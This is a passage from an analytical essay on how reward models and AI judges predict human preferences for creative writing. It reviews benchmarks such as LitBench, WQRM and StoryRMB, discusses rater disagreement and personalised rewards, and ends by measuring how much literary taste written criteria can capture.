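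When Zhang and colleagues examined a sample of the disputed pairs by hand, they traced only 14% of the disputes in one collection and 24% in the other to mistakes in the answers. Length was a more common cause, at 38% and 44%, and aesthetic taste accounted for 14% and 22%, though a dispute could have several causes. Few of these answers were fiction, where taste presumably matters more. The findings are some evidence against a defence developers might give for using a single score, that disagreement is carelessness which a reward model ought to average away.

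Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected far more opinions per item. For 50 open-ended requests that people had sent to chatbots, they had 25 people judge each of 750 answers and 500 pairs of answers, a total of 31,250 judgments. They compared the average human preference for each pair with the difference between the scores various models gave the two answers. The table shows rank correlations, where 1 means the two orderings match perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

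| Source of the score | All 500 pairs | 325 most disputed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B reward model | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| INF-ORM 70B reward model | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Nemotron 70B reward model | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| GPT-4o as model judge | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Predictability of the text to Tulu 3 70B | 0.46 | 0.32 |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that reward models are poorly calibrated where people disagree, but the drop in correlation on disputed pairs is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Disputed pairs are by definition those where the average preference is close to zero, so the remaining differences between them depend a lot on which 25 people happened to answer, and even a perfect model would correlate less well with them.

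As a rough check, the last row gives scores from an ordinary language model, which measure only how predictable each answer is. Across more than 50 language models, scores of this kind mostly lost between a third and a half of their correlation on the disputed pairs. Five of the six reward models lost more than half, and the sixth had almost no correlation to begin with. So the reward models probably have some extra trouble with disputed pairs, although with 325 pairs any single figure could easily be off by 0.05.

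The middle column may be more worrying, because even on all the pairs, five of the six reward models followed human preferences less well than simple predictability did. All six date from around 2024 and ranked near the top of a standard benchmark. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute the paper's better-known half, which argues that different models write much the same thing, but their criticisms don't concern these ratings.

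### When the user asks for something unpopular

Pooling should do less harm when users state what they want, because their taste is no longer hidden. Given a request for an experimental story, a reward model can score the answers as an admirer of such stories would. But this only works if the model gives the request more weight than general taste when the two conflict.

Image reward models sometimes give the lower score to the picture that better fits the request. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Position: Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*. They took 300 captions of ordinary photographs and had a language model rewrite each one to ask for qualities that raters normally mark down, such as blur, bad lighting, distorted objects or an unhappy mood. Image generators then made one picture from the original caption and one from the rewritten caption. Reward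 models scored both pictures against the rewritten caption, and the researchers checked whether the picture that fitted it better got the higher score. Another AI model, Qwen3-VL, judged which picture fitted better, and its judgments agreed well with people's (a kappa of 0.80).

HPSv3, a 2025 reward model for images, got only 38% of the pairs right, usually scoring the conventionally attractive picture above the one requested. Its predecessor HPSv2.1 got 57% right, and PickScore 85%. CLIP-L and BLIP-L, older models that match pictures to captions and weren't trained on preferences, scored 91% and 97%. Several of the reward models were built on models like these, so the requests can't have been too complicated for them to follow.

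PickScore's result suggests that a reward model can learn from preferences and still take requests into account. HPSv3's training data may help explain why it did so much worse. According to Guo and colleagues, its developers accepted only annotators who agreed with professional artists at least 80% of the time, and trained only on pairs where confidence in the annotators' shared verdict exceeded 95%. This filtering produces consistent labels but removes most of the evidence that people differ. Guo and colleagues didn't test whether it caused the failure.

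They found the same pattern in some image generators. With DanceFlux, a version of the Flux generator tuned to human preferences, the picture made from the rewritten request matched that request better than the ordinary picture did in only about 36% of cases. But Google's Nano Banana followed such requests well and also made attractive pictures by default, so developers don't have to choose between these abilities.

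Reward models also gave low scores to real art. HPSv3 gave Munch's *The Scream* 5.23, while attractive AI images typically get between 10 and 15. The model learned mainly from photographs and AI images, so it may be unfamiliar with paintings. Guo and colleagues reply that a generator trained on its scores will avoid such styles whatever the reason for the low scores, which seems right.

Future readers can't supply labels at all. *We Built a Salon, We Called It Alignment*, a short workshop paper, argues that a reward model trained on the taste of Paris in the 1860s would have scored Manet's *Olympia* below the average academic painting. That score would have accurately predicted what people liked at the time.

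### Ways to keep the disagreement

*Distributional reward models* predict a range of scores for each text instead of one number. In the simplest version, the model gives each text a mean μ and a spread s, and the chance that A beats B is

Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, another S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. An even split on one pair still says nothing about spread, because equal means give 50% whatever the spreads are. The model has to learn spread from how a text does against many others. A divisive story beats better-liked stories surprisingly often and loses to worse ones surprisingly often. For instance, a story whose mean is one point below its rival's will win 8% of the time if both have a spread of 0.5, but 31% if its own spread is 2.

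Predicting a spread of scores instead of a single score does help a model notice disagreement. In a 2025 conference paper, Zhang and colleagues report that their distributional models raised the AUC for telling disputed pairs from agreed ones by 0.16 over standard reward models, a sizeable gain given that guessing scores 0.5. But the spread doesn't explain why raters disagree, and careless raters can produce the same pattern as two groups who sincerely prefer different things.

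The developer must also decide how to use the spread in predicted scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues used it to make a reward model more cautious. They trained models on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness labels, without marking which was which. The standard model scored the harmful answer higher on 25% of *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. A distributional model that scored each answer near the bottom of its predicted range reduced this to 13%, and its accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. The same caution could be a mistake for fiction, because scoring a story by the reaction of its least satisfied readers penalises anything that divides people. It would probably favour inoffensive stories even more than pooling does.

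*Personalised reward models* give each reader their own score. Learning a complete reward model for every person would take far too many labels, so the usual idea is to learn a few components from everyone and then only a set of weights for each reader:

r(reader, text) = w₁ f₁(text) + w₂ f₂(text) + …

One component might track suspense and another formal invention, although training may not produce components that are so easy to name. Because readers share the same components, a few choices can reveal a lot about a new reader. In the three-group example, someone who picks the experimental story over the thriller has an 81% chance of being a literary reader, up from 33% before the choice.

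How much personalisation helps a reader depends on how far apart tastes are. In that example, readers would choose their group's favourite over the pooled winner only 60% of the time, so it helps a little. It would help much more if the two groups had strongly opposed tastes. Real people are also harder to sort than invented groups. In Prolific's chatbot data, people's demographics and the reasons they had given in the past did very little to predict what they would choose. Personalisation might help more with fiction, where taste seems to be more personal, but a developer would need many labels from the same people to find out. A personalised system also has to store a profile of each reader, and may keep giving them what they already like.

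A developer can also decide in advance whose judgment counts, for example by weighting experts' labels more heavily. This is easy to do, and it makes explicit a choice that pooling otherwise leaves to whoever supplied the most labels. But the weights may have to be extreme to change the ranking. In the three-group example, literary readers would need to supply about 81% of the labels before the experimental story came first. At that point everyone else's labels have almost no effect on the ranking, and the developer has to justify that to them.

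### In defence of the average

A general chatbot often has no information about the person asking for a story. An average of many people's tastes is then a reasonable guess, and arguably a fairer one than the taste of the developer's staff. The family drama is a good default because each group likes it nearly as much as its favourite, whereas the thriller would bore most of the literary readers.

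Pooling also has mathematical support. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the pooled reward ranks texts by their average value if hidden differences between raters affect every text in the same way, like random noise added to its value. The ranking goes wrong when some texts divide people much more than others. Pooling is therefore safest for qualities like clarity, which most readers want in similar amounts, and riskiest for unusual stories with a few devoted admirers.

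Guo and colleagues accept that a system may follow general preferences by default, but object when the default overrides an explicit request. Against the argument from majority taste, they say that serving a minority needn't make the product worse for anyone else. Nano Banana's results support this, at least for images. The defence of pooling people's preferences into one score justifies a starting point for users who haven't said what they want, but not marking down a deliberately ugly picture or a deliberately clumsy narrator when someone has asked for one. It also doesn't require a writing model to make the same safe choice 95% of the time, since a developer can keep the pooled reward and optimise the model less strongly for it.

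## How well models predict literary preference

In some published tests, reward models predict which of two stories people will prefer no better than guessing, and in others they are right about 80% of the time. Part of this spread comes from the models, but much of it comes from the tests, which differ in who chose between the texts, who wrote them, and what else distinguished the preferred texts from the rejected ones.

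### Predicting Reddit's votes

The largest set of labels comes from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories in response to prompts and readers upvote the ones they like. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) turns these votes into 43,827 preference pairs for training and 2,480 for testing. The training stories date from before 2023 and the test stories from later. People wrote both stories in each pair, so a model can't do well by telling human prose from machine prose.

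Upvotes depend on more than a story's quality. Earlier posts have more time to collect votes, and longer stories tend to win. Fein and colleagues therefore kept only pairs in which the more popular story was posted later, and they required a clear difference in votes. The longer story still won 65% of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often.

The same small model, Llama 3.2 1B, did better on the test when trained on the 43,827 filtered pairs than when trained on either of two much larger, rougher sets. With over a million pairs but no correction for length, it levelled off at about 70% and usually preferred the longer story. With 395,000 pairs and no control for posting time, it levelled off at about 65%.

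After training on the filtered pairs, a scalar reward model built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama agreed with the votes on 78% of the test pairs. Among models used as judges with no training for the task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best at 73%, while GPT-4.1 reached 70% and Llama 3.1 8B reached 58%. Training on Reddit's past choices therefore raised accuracy by about 20 points for a model of that size. Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs and found that the winners often had an unexpected twist or a good joke, while many of the losers felt dry or confusing.

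The reward model was also tested on machine-written stories. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and 46 people in the US and UK compared the stories the reward model scored highest and lowest. They chose the higher-scoring story 57% of the time and the lower-scoring one 41%. The 57% is well below 78%, even though each pair had the largest score gap among the 64 stories. Claude 3.7 Sonnet performed at chance.

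Some of this drop is unavoidable, because upvotes combine many people's opinions while the new test counts individual choices. If these readers agreed as little as the general readers in the imitation experiment, even a perfect model would match one reader's choices only 54% to 64% of the time. But the drop still matters to anyone who uses such a model to grade AI writing. *Unlearning Sycophancy Improves Machine Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on LitBench as one of its measures of creativity, and justifies the choice by citing the model's above-75% agreement with people, which was measured on pairs of human stories.

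### Learning from experts' edits

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, tried to teach a reward model expert taste from far less data. They started from 1,282 short paragraphs that chatbots had written and professional writers had then edited. They treated the edited version as the better one, and each version also has a quality score from 1 to 10. In one paragraph, a narrator waits in a car in heavy rain. Among other things, the editor cut the claim that the rain was "drumming out a rhythm that seemed to match the beat of my heart", and the score rose from 3.3 to 7.0. Because both versions describe the same events, a model can learn from the pair what an expert would change about the prose, but almost nothing about plot.

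They trained ten versions of a Writing Quality Reward Model (WQRM) on 1,000 of these paragraphs. The best was a small model that reads text but can't generate it. It learned both to pick the edited version and to predict the scores.

They tested it on their Writing Quality benchmark, which combines five older collections into 4,729 judgments. Four of the collections list every pair twice, once in each order, so the benchmark has about 3,300 different pairs. The table gives the percentage each model got right. Pangram is the AI detector from the imitation experiment, Skywork is a general-purpose scalar reward model, and o1 and o3 are OpenAI models that reason before answering.

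| Collection | Texts compared | WQRM | Pangram | o3 | o1 | GPT-4o | Skywork 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | Famous author, AI | 99.8 | 100.0 | 67.7 | 25.8 | 7.5 | 90.3 |
| Art or Artifice | New Yorker story, AI stories | 80.6 | 72.6 | 85.4 | 67.4 | 56.2 | 68.1 |
| LAMP | AI drafts, edited drafts | 72.6 | 56.5 | 41.4 | 39.8 | 37.8 | 54.2 |
| Style Mimic | Famous author, MFA student | 67.3 | 47.3 | 67.5 | 68.7 | 47.7 | 34.0 |
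| LMArena | Two AI answers | 51.0 | 48.4 | 59.6 | 56.7 | 55.4 | 55.8 |
| Overall | | 74.3 | 65.0 | 64.3 | 51.7 | 40.9 | 60.5 |

Experts judged the Art or Artifice and LAMP pairs, and members of the public judged the LMArena pairs. Nobody compared the texts in the other two collections, where the benchmark labels the famous author's text as better by assumption. That assumption is reasonable when the author is Alice Munro and the other text is by GPT-4o.

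The overall figure is an unweighted average of the five rows, so Synthetic Mirror counts for a fifth of it. On Synthetic Mirror, GPT-4o chose the AI-written paragraph over the author's more than nine times out of ten, an example of model judges' tendency to choose AI prose. Without that row, WQRM averages 68% and GPT-4o 49%, and the gap shrinks from 33 points to 19. WQRM's total is also slightly inflated because the version reported is the best of ten, selected by their scores on this benchmark. The other nine scored between 48% and 73%.

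### Taste, or recognising AI prose

Pangram only estimates whether a machine wrote a text, yet it scores 65.0% overall. That is 15 points above chance, compared with 24 for WQRM. Pangram gets nearly every pair right when one text is by a human and the other by an AI, and performs at chance on the rest.

WQRM's training makes similar behavior likely. All of its training data began as chatbot prose, and the editors mostly removed what made it sound like a chatbot. A model that learns to penalize those habits will score almost any New Yorker author above GPT-4o, whether or not it can tell a good New Yorker story from a dull one.

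Style Mimic is the best check, because it contains no AI text. A model has to tell a well-known author's passage from an MFA student's imitation of it. WQRM scored 67.3%, which is clearly better than chance, since the standard error for 150 pairs is about four points. So it learned something about prose beyond how to detect AI text. But o1 scored 68.7% without any training for the task, and GPT-4o scored 67.3% after seeing five examples. Both may have had an unfair advantage, because passages by authors like Joan Didion could well have been in their training data. Larger Llama models trained on the same edits scored between 36% and 54%, so training on edits doesn't reliably teach this skill.

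WQRM performs at chance on the LMArena votes. This may be a result of successful training on experts' edits, since experts and general readers judged prose very differently in the imitation experiment. The models not trained on those edits didn't do much better, and the best of them, o3, scored 59.6%.

Another benchmark complicates the idea that WQRM is mainly an AI detector. *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng et al., 2026) introduced StoryRMB, in which a model must pick the preferred story out of four, so guessing scores 25%. In 509 of its 1,133 items, the preferred story is a human one from r/WritingPrompts and the other three come from AI models. A perfect detector would get all 509 right and score at least 45% overall. WQRM scored 24.0%. It may have learned to recognise a few faults of chatbot paragraphs that New Yorker authors avoid but amateur writers on Reddit also make.

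Xia and colleagues faced the same risk when they trained their own reward model. They first paired human-written text, as the winner, with an AI continuation, as the loser. The resulting model scored below 30% on StoryRMB, and they suspect it had learned superficial differences between human and machine language. They then had language models write both continuations, but let only one of them see how the human author had continued. Both texts in a pair now sounded machine-written, so the model could no longer rely on those differences.

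WQRM's strongest result comes from a test that used only AI-written text. Chakrabarty and colleagues took 100 drafts by GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, covering fiction, non-fiction and marketing, and had fine-tuned versions of the same models produce 20 edited versions of each. Nine professional writers, three per set, then independently ranked the draft, a random edit and the edit WQRM scored highest. The top-scoring edit had an average rank of 1.58, against 2.09 for the random edit and 2.26 for the draft, so most of the improvement came from WQRM's selection rather than from the editing itself.

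Experts agreed with WQRM about which text was better 66% of the time, and 72.2% when its scores were more than a point apart. For individual experts, agreement rose from 55% when the scores were within half a point to 80% when they differed by more than three points. The size of the gap therefore helps predict whether experts will agree with WQRM, at least for edits of chatbot drafts. The score also still predicted expert preference when it was used to choose the best of 20 candidates, which is a mild form of optimisation.

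The scale is less trustworthy outside that setting. To make WQRM score published prose, Chakrabarty and colleagues added 180 paragraphs to its training data and assigned the scores themselves: 10 for award-winning authors and 7.5 for MFA students published in literary magazines. The retrained model gave award-winning authors a median score of 8.9 and AI models working from short prompts between 4.8 and 6.6. Most of the authors were not in its training data, so the model had generalised, but it had partly learned to rank writers by reputation.

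### When AI judges supply the labels

AI models wrote all four stories in each of the remaining 624 items of StoryRMB. Four AI judges also did much of the labelling, by scoring every story. People ranked the stories themselves in the 230 items where the judges' rankings disagreed strongly. In the other 394, people only checked the AI ranking, which was kept if they couldn't decide.

This seems to have made the AI-only items much easier for other AI judges. When Xia and colleagues prompted a language model to score the stories, a common method, it picked the preferred story in 94% of the AI-only items but in 54% of those with a human story. People seldom agree on the best of four stories anywhere near 94% of the time, so presumably much of that figure comes from AI judges agreeing with other AI judges.

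A score on a four-way choice also needs converting before it can go beside the others. Suppose the preferred story leads each of the other three by the same amount d in a model's scores, and the model's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula extended to four options. Then

P(picks the preferred story out of four) = e^d / (e^d + 3)

and its accuracy on a single pair would be e^d / (e^d + 1). GPT-4o, the best existing model in the test, scored 66.3%, which corresponds to about 86% on pairs. Xia and colleagues' own model, StoryReward-Qwen, scored 75.0%, equivalent to about 90%. The conversion is rough, but it shows that GPT-4o's result is much better than it looks next to LitBench's 73%, and label-making by AI judges probably explains some of that.

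StoryReward was trained on about 100,000 pairs of stories, but only about 6,000 of those pairs are based on what readers did, measured by reading counts on the Chinese site Douban. In about 30,000 others, the rejected story is a human-written one that a language model deliberately made worse. StoryReward still did well when tested against human rankings. Annotators ranked 16 stories by Llama 3.1 70B for each of about 100 prompts, and StoryReward's choice ranked below another reward model's in fewer than 30% of comparisons. However, it may rely on a surface cue, because the stories it chooses tend to mix very short and very long sentences even more than the preferred stories do.

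### Choosing between competent texts

WritingPreferenceBench, the benchmark from *Beyond Correctness*, has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts written by 20 language models. It aims to match the texts in each pair on correctness and length. A filter first removed texts with serious errors. Eleven trained annotators then rated the rest from 0 (incoherent) to 3 (creative and fit to publish). A pair went into the benchmark if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text and the scores differed by at least a point.

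Four scalar reward models averaged 52.7% across the two languages. One of them, AceMath, is designed to judge solutions to math problems, so its poor result isn't surprising. Another, RM-Mistral-7B, got 62.6% of the 1,200 English pairs right, far more than chance could explain. Fourteen model judges from 2025 averaged 53.9%. Doubao-1.5-Pro did best on English, at 68.7%. It was made by ByteDance, whose researchers also helped build the benchmark. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 65.7%, Claude 4 Opus 61.0% and o3 48.1%.

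The English results for AceMath and for Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model are identical in seven of eight genres and differ by one point in the eighth. Two unrelated models would almost never match this closely, so one row is probably a copying error, which makes the average for scalar models less certain.

The paper also emphasizes how unstable models are across genres. AceMath's accuracy on Chinese poetry, for example, is 18.2%, against 61.5% on role-playing. But 18.2% is two out of 11, and every scalar model's score on Chinese poetry is consistent with a set of 11 pairs. Although the paper says each category has at least 20 pairs in each language, the Chinese percentages imply 11 pairs for poetry, 11 for scripts and 13 for role-playing. The sizes inferred this way for all eight genres add up to exactly 600.

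With 11 pairs, the standard error of accuracy is about 15 points. Guessing at random on every Chinese pair would produce a standard deviation across genres of about 10 points, and the paper reports between 8 and 11 for the scalar models, so the Chinese results are not evidence of instability. In English, random guessing would produce about 7 points. Some models vary more than that, mainly because they do so badly on 23 pairs of scripts.

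The preferred English texts are also longer on average, at 1,450 words compared with 840 for the rejected ones. A few very long texts account for much of the difference, since the medians are 962 and 792. Scoring a rule that always picks the longer text would show how well length alone predicts the preference.

This benchmark is still hard for later models. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, included 263 of the benchmark's pairs in LongJudgeBench, a set of tests for models that judge long texts. They showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results.

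| Model judge | Accuracy | Verdict changed with order |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 63.9% | 21.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 61.6% | 16.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 59.1% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.8% | 43.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.4% | 62.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 55.9% | 10.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.7% | 46.0% |

The standard error is about three points, so most of the differences between neighbours in this table mean little. Sensitivity to the order of the texts, shown in the second column, explains some of the low scores. A judge that picks the same position in both orders is right once, so it scores 50% on that pair whatever its taste. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did this on 62% of pairs. To reach 58.4% overall, it must have been right on about 72% of the pairs where it chose the same text in both orders. GPT-5.2 was right on only about 55% of such pairs, so order isn't the main reason for its low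 score. Giving the judges a rubric raised GPT-5.2's score to 57.2% and left the others about the same or slightly worse.

The much older and smaller Qwen3-32B came first in this table, so greater general ability doesn't seem to make a model better at this task. Stronger models than those tested here have since come out and may do better.

### Whether writing out reasons helps

Generative reward models, which reason before they judge, predicted subjective preferences better than scalar ones in *Beyond Correctness*, averaging about 65% across three models and two languages, against 52.7% for scalar models. The paper concludes that the gap is much larger, 81.8% against 52.7%, but 81.8% is the score of one generative model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, on English pairs. That model scored 73.3% on Chinese, and the other two scored between 50.3% and 62.6%. On English, the scalar model RM-Mistral-7B matched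 or beat two of the three generative models.

Reasoning can't fully explain the best model's score either. RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B, a model of the same size and series that also reasons first, scored 56.8% on English, 25 points lower. The two started from different base models. Another reasoning reward model, RRM-7B, scored 44.7% on the benchmark in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026).

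Comparisons that change only whether the model reasons are more informative. Fein and colleagues trained models to read two LitBench stories and answer with a single letter, A or B. The best of these reached 78%, about the same as the scalar reward model. Accuracy fell to 72% when they trained models to write an explanation first. The explanations came from GPT-4.1, which scores only 70% on LitBench, so the models may have learned its judgment as well as its prose. In LongJudgeBench, turning on reasoning for Qwen3-32B added two points, which is within the margin of error.

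Chakrabarty and colleagues found a larger benefit. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write reasons for the experts' edits, using a few examples by professional writers. A 70-billion-parameter Llama trained only to pick the better paragraph scored 57.6% on their benchmark, and one also trained to give reasons scored 67.3%. Nearly all of the gain came from the two collections that include human texts alongside AI ones, and the model still did worse than guessing on Style Mimic. A third version, trained with the reasons but tested without seeing or writing any, scored 70.2%, so reasons can evidently help a model learn even if it doesn't write them when it judges.

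Long texts may be particularly hard for generative reward models, which write reasons for their judgments. *RMGAP* (2026) tests reward models on a wide range of preferences. A scalar model and a generative one both scored about 66% on its reasoning tasks, but on writing tasks the scalar model scored 67.7% and the generative one 62.4%. The paper suggests that surface variation in longer answers distracts the generative models.

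*EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points to a weakness in the usual way of training generative reward models, which is to reward the model whenever its verdict matches the label. Because there are only two possible verdicts, a model with worthless reasons is still right about half the time, and training then reinforces those reasons too. This is less of a problem in mathematics, where bad reasoning rarely produces the right number.

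Their remedy is to reward good reasons separately. A second model, which has learned from human critiques, lists the points that a sound judgment of the two texts should mention. It then counts how many the critique covers correctly (m), leaves out (u) and gets wrong (e), and computes

q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

A critique that covers three points, omits one and gets one wrong has q = 6/9, or about 0.67. The reward is 1 plus a multiple of q if the verdict is right and zero if it is wrong, so a persuasive case for the wrong text gets no reward. Only 12,000 of the 60,000 training pairs came with a human critique. The method improved two fairly small models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 12B, on all seven benchmarks in the study, including LitBench and the LMArena part of the Writing Quality benchmark.

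Writing out reasons doesn't reliably make a model better at predicting literary preference. It seems to help when the reasons resemble those of people with good judgment, and it can hurt when they come from a mediocre judge.

### Why the scores differ so much

Versions of Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model appear in several of these tests, and their accuracy ranges from well above chance to well below it depending on which texts are compared. The model scores 93% on RewardBench, a general benchmark for reward models. On the Writing Quality benchmark, it scores 90% on pairs that compare a famous author with an AI, but 34% on pairs that compare a famous author with a student. It gets 53% of the English pairs right on WritingPreferenceBench, and its 31% on StoryRMB corresponds to about 57% on pairs.

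For models trained to judge writing, the match between training labels and test labels seems to matter most.

| Test | Best untrained judge | Best model trained on similar labels |
|---|---|---|
| LitBench | 73% | 78% |
| LAMP pairs | 41% | 76% |
| StoryRMB, guessing gives 25% | 66% | 75% |
| LMArena pairs | 60% | |
| WritingPreferenceBench, English | 69% | |

Models reached 75% accuracy or more when researchers had training data of the same kind as the test. Without such data, the best judges mostly stayed below 70%, except on pairs that a model can decide by recognising AI prose. WQRM, for example, predicts experts' choices among edited drafts fairly well, but it loses this ability on crowd votes and on StoryRMB.

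How much the two texts differ also affects how well models predict preferences. LitBench drops pairs with similar vote counts, and two strangers answering the same prompt may write very different stories. Two competent answers from recent chatbots are more alike, so readers have less reason to prefer one. Averaging over more readers probably helps too. Every LitBench story had at least 10 upvotes, while WritingPreferenceBench used three annotators per pair, so one person's taste could have more influence on the result.

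RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B's 81.8% doesn't fit this account, as nobody has reported training it on labels like those in WritingPreferenceBench. The paper is inconsistent about how well the model did. Its text gives 64.5% as the best generative score on Chinese, while its table gives 73.3%, and elsewhere the text puts the best bilingual model at 62.5%. If the higher figures hold up on new pairs, a small model can learn a good deal of literary preference from general training, and finding out why this one scored so much higher than the related model at 56.8% would be more useful than another benchmark.

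## What written criteria miss

If developers could write down what readers like, they would have little need for a trained reward model, because a rubric is easier to inspect and correct. Whether a rubric can replace the model depends on how much of people's taste written criteria can capture. Spangher and colleagues tried to measure this by comparing how well written criteria and trained models predict the same choices. They call the difference the *articulability gap*.

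### Knowing more than one can tell

In 1966 the philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". Knowledge that we can't put into words is called *tacit*. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) cites Polanyi's example of a pianist who falters when they pay attention to their fingers. Philosophers have made similar claims about moral judgment.

The sociologist Harry Collins later distinguished three kinds of tacit knowledge. People could state *relational* knowledge but don't, perhaps because nobody has asked. *Somatic* knowledge is in the body, such as how to balance on a bicycle. *Collective* knowledge belongs to a group whose norms keep changing, and people learn it by taking part in the group. Collins thinks people won't be able to make collective knowledge explicit in the foreseeable future.

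The reason knowledge is tacit matters to someone writing a rubric. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) contrasts knowledge that would take too long to write down with knowledge that no description could capture. It places Collins's account of cycling in the first group, because the physics can be explained but riders can't compute it fast enough. The paper itself argues that tacit knowledge belongs in the second group. If literary taste would merely take too long to write down, longer rubrics and faster judges should eventually capture it.

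### Three ways to predict the same choice

The 42 tasks cover fiction, humour, journalism, academic papers, law and policy, mathematics and software. Some labels record a single decision-maker's verdict, such as the acceptance of a paper, while others record an expert's picks from a pool or the votes of a crowd. Crowds supplied nearly all of the 317 million judgments, including about 219 million reactions to news tweets and 76 million upvotes on jokes. One fiction task uses 5.7 million upvotes on 96,080 stories from r/WritingPrompts.

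For each task, Spangher and colleagues compared three predictors.

- The *program model* uses only what code can compute from a text, such as how its paragraphs are laid out.
- The *criteria model* adds written criteria, such as "micro-tension keeps pages turning". A language model, Gemma 4 31B, reads the whole text and scores it on one criterion at a time, and a statistical model learns how much weight each score deserves.
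- The *full model* is Llama 3.1 8B trained directly on the texts and their labels. One version also sees the criterion scores, and the study reports whichever version did better.

On the Reddit stories, the program model's AUC was 0.609, the criteria model's 0.665 and the full model's 0.792. Guessing gives 0.5, so Spangher and colleagues subtract that from each figure and divide:

articulated share = (0.665 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5) = 0.165 / 0.292 ≈ 57%

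On this measure, written criteria account for 57% of what the full model can predict about which stories Reddit users upvote. The other 43% is the articulability gap. Both the numerator and the denominator are open to question, because better criteria would raise the first, and the second would be inflated if the full model relies on something other than taste.

### Searching for criteria

The study searched for criteria instead of having people write new ones. The main search showed a language model some texts with their labels and asked what distinguished the preferred ones, then showed it texts that the resulting criteria got wrong and asked for more. The search also drew on 53,413 criteria that people had written in online rubrics, professional guides and community rules. An automatic procedure then reworded each criterion so the judge would apply it more consistently. For the stories,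 the AUC rose from 0.607 with eight criteria to 0.665 with 144, and was levelling off at about 0.668.

To estimate what the search had missed, Spangher and colleagues borrowed *capture-recapture*, which ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has not yet seen. If a third of the latest catch is new, many species probably remain. Write μ for the share of the last round's proposals that no earlier round had produced, and G for the AUC that the search has added. If the search tends to find valuable criteria first, the undiscovered ones should add at most

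G × μ / (1 − μ)

For the stories, G was 0.015 and μ was 0.367, which gives 0.009. New criteria were still appearing, but they barely improved predictions anymore.

Spangher and colleagues tested the bound by cutting searches short and checking whether the later gains stayed within it. They report success at all 30 cuts in a footnote but at 18 of 30 in the appendix, with two borderline cases. Most failures came early in a search, and from the third round on the bound held in 13 of 16 cases.

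A comparison with other search methods is more damaging. One of them trains a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that breaks a text's representation into separate features, and has a language model name the features that predict the label. Adding the criteria from three such methods raised the AUC for stories from 0.665 to 0.703, about four times the gain that the bound allowed. The bound therefore estimates only what more of the same search would find. Spangher and colleagues responded by adding the bound's 0.009 to the combined result, for a ceiling of 0.712. With that ceiling, the articulated share is 73%, although the main text still gives 57%.

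### Removing what isn't taste

The full model may predict votes from cues unrelated to a story's quality. To find such cues, Spangher and colleagues scrambled the words of each text. If a criterion supposedly about pacing still predicts votes after scrambling, it must be measuring something else, such as vocabulary or length. They also checked whether a criterion still predicted votes among texts that shared a suspicious feature. Finally, a language model decided whether each feature concerned the work itself or how it was posted and selected. To test the procedure, they added a footnote mark to 55% of popular jokes and 15% of the others, and the procedure detected the mark.

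They deleted some cues from the texts and compared like with like for others. For the rest, they estimated how much of a model's score the cues could predict and subtracted that part. Subtracting 70 cues from the full model's scores for stories lowered its AUC towards 0.73. With that value the articulated share is

0.165 / (0.73 − 0.5) ≈ 72%

| Full model's AUC | Main search's criteria (0.665) | Ceiling from all the searches (0.712) |
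|---|---|---|
| 0.792, before subtraction | 57% | 73% |
| 0.73, after subtraction | 72% | 92% |

Using the appendix's corrected AUC of 0.737 would lower the bottom row by two or three points. That row also overstates how much the criteria capture, because the correction applies only to the full model. Even so, the share for this one task could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to about 90%.

Spangher and colleagues base their headline figure on the uncorrected 0.792. They treat the corrected value as a lower bound, because the subtraction also removes real quality that accompanies a cue, as when a longer story is also a better one. The objection is fair here, since the most predictive cues for stories include short, staccato paragraphs and the amount of dialogue punctuation, which are partly matters of style. In their preferred test, they give a predictor all the criteria and all 70 cues, then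 add the full model's score. Adding the score raised the AUC by 0.099, so the full model picks up something that the criteria and the listed cues miss.

Timing seems to account for part of the gap. A story's posting time and position in the thread predict its votes with an AUC of 0.829, better than any of the models that read the story. Adding timing to the list of cues reduced the gap measured this way from 0.097 to 0.037. Comparing only stories from similar positions in the thread shrank it much less, by about 30%. Early posting attracts votes, and committed authors may both post early and write differently, so the effects of timing and writing are hard to separate. LitBench, which uses the same forum, reduces this problem by controlling for posting time.

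The gap also depends on how much data the full model gets. It trained on nearly 77,000 stories, while the criteria model's weights came from about 7,000. A text model trained on 6,000 stories reached only 0.714, and the criteria's share is 77% when measured against that model. Extra examples probably help a large model more than they help a formula with 144 inputs, so this doesn't make the original comparison unfair. But the 43% depends as much on which two models are compared as on readers.

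When Spangher and colleagues subtracted cues, the full model still beat the criteria in only three of the 13 tasks they checked. Stories were one of the three, so the evidence for a gap is stronger for fiction than for most of the other fields.

### Experts, jokes and proofs

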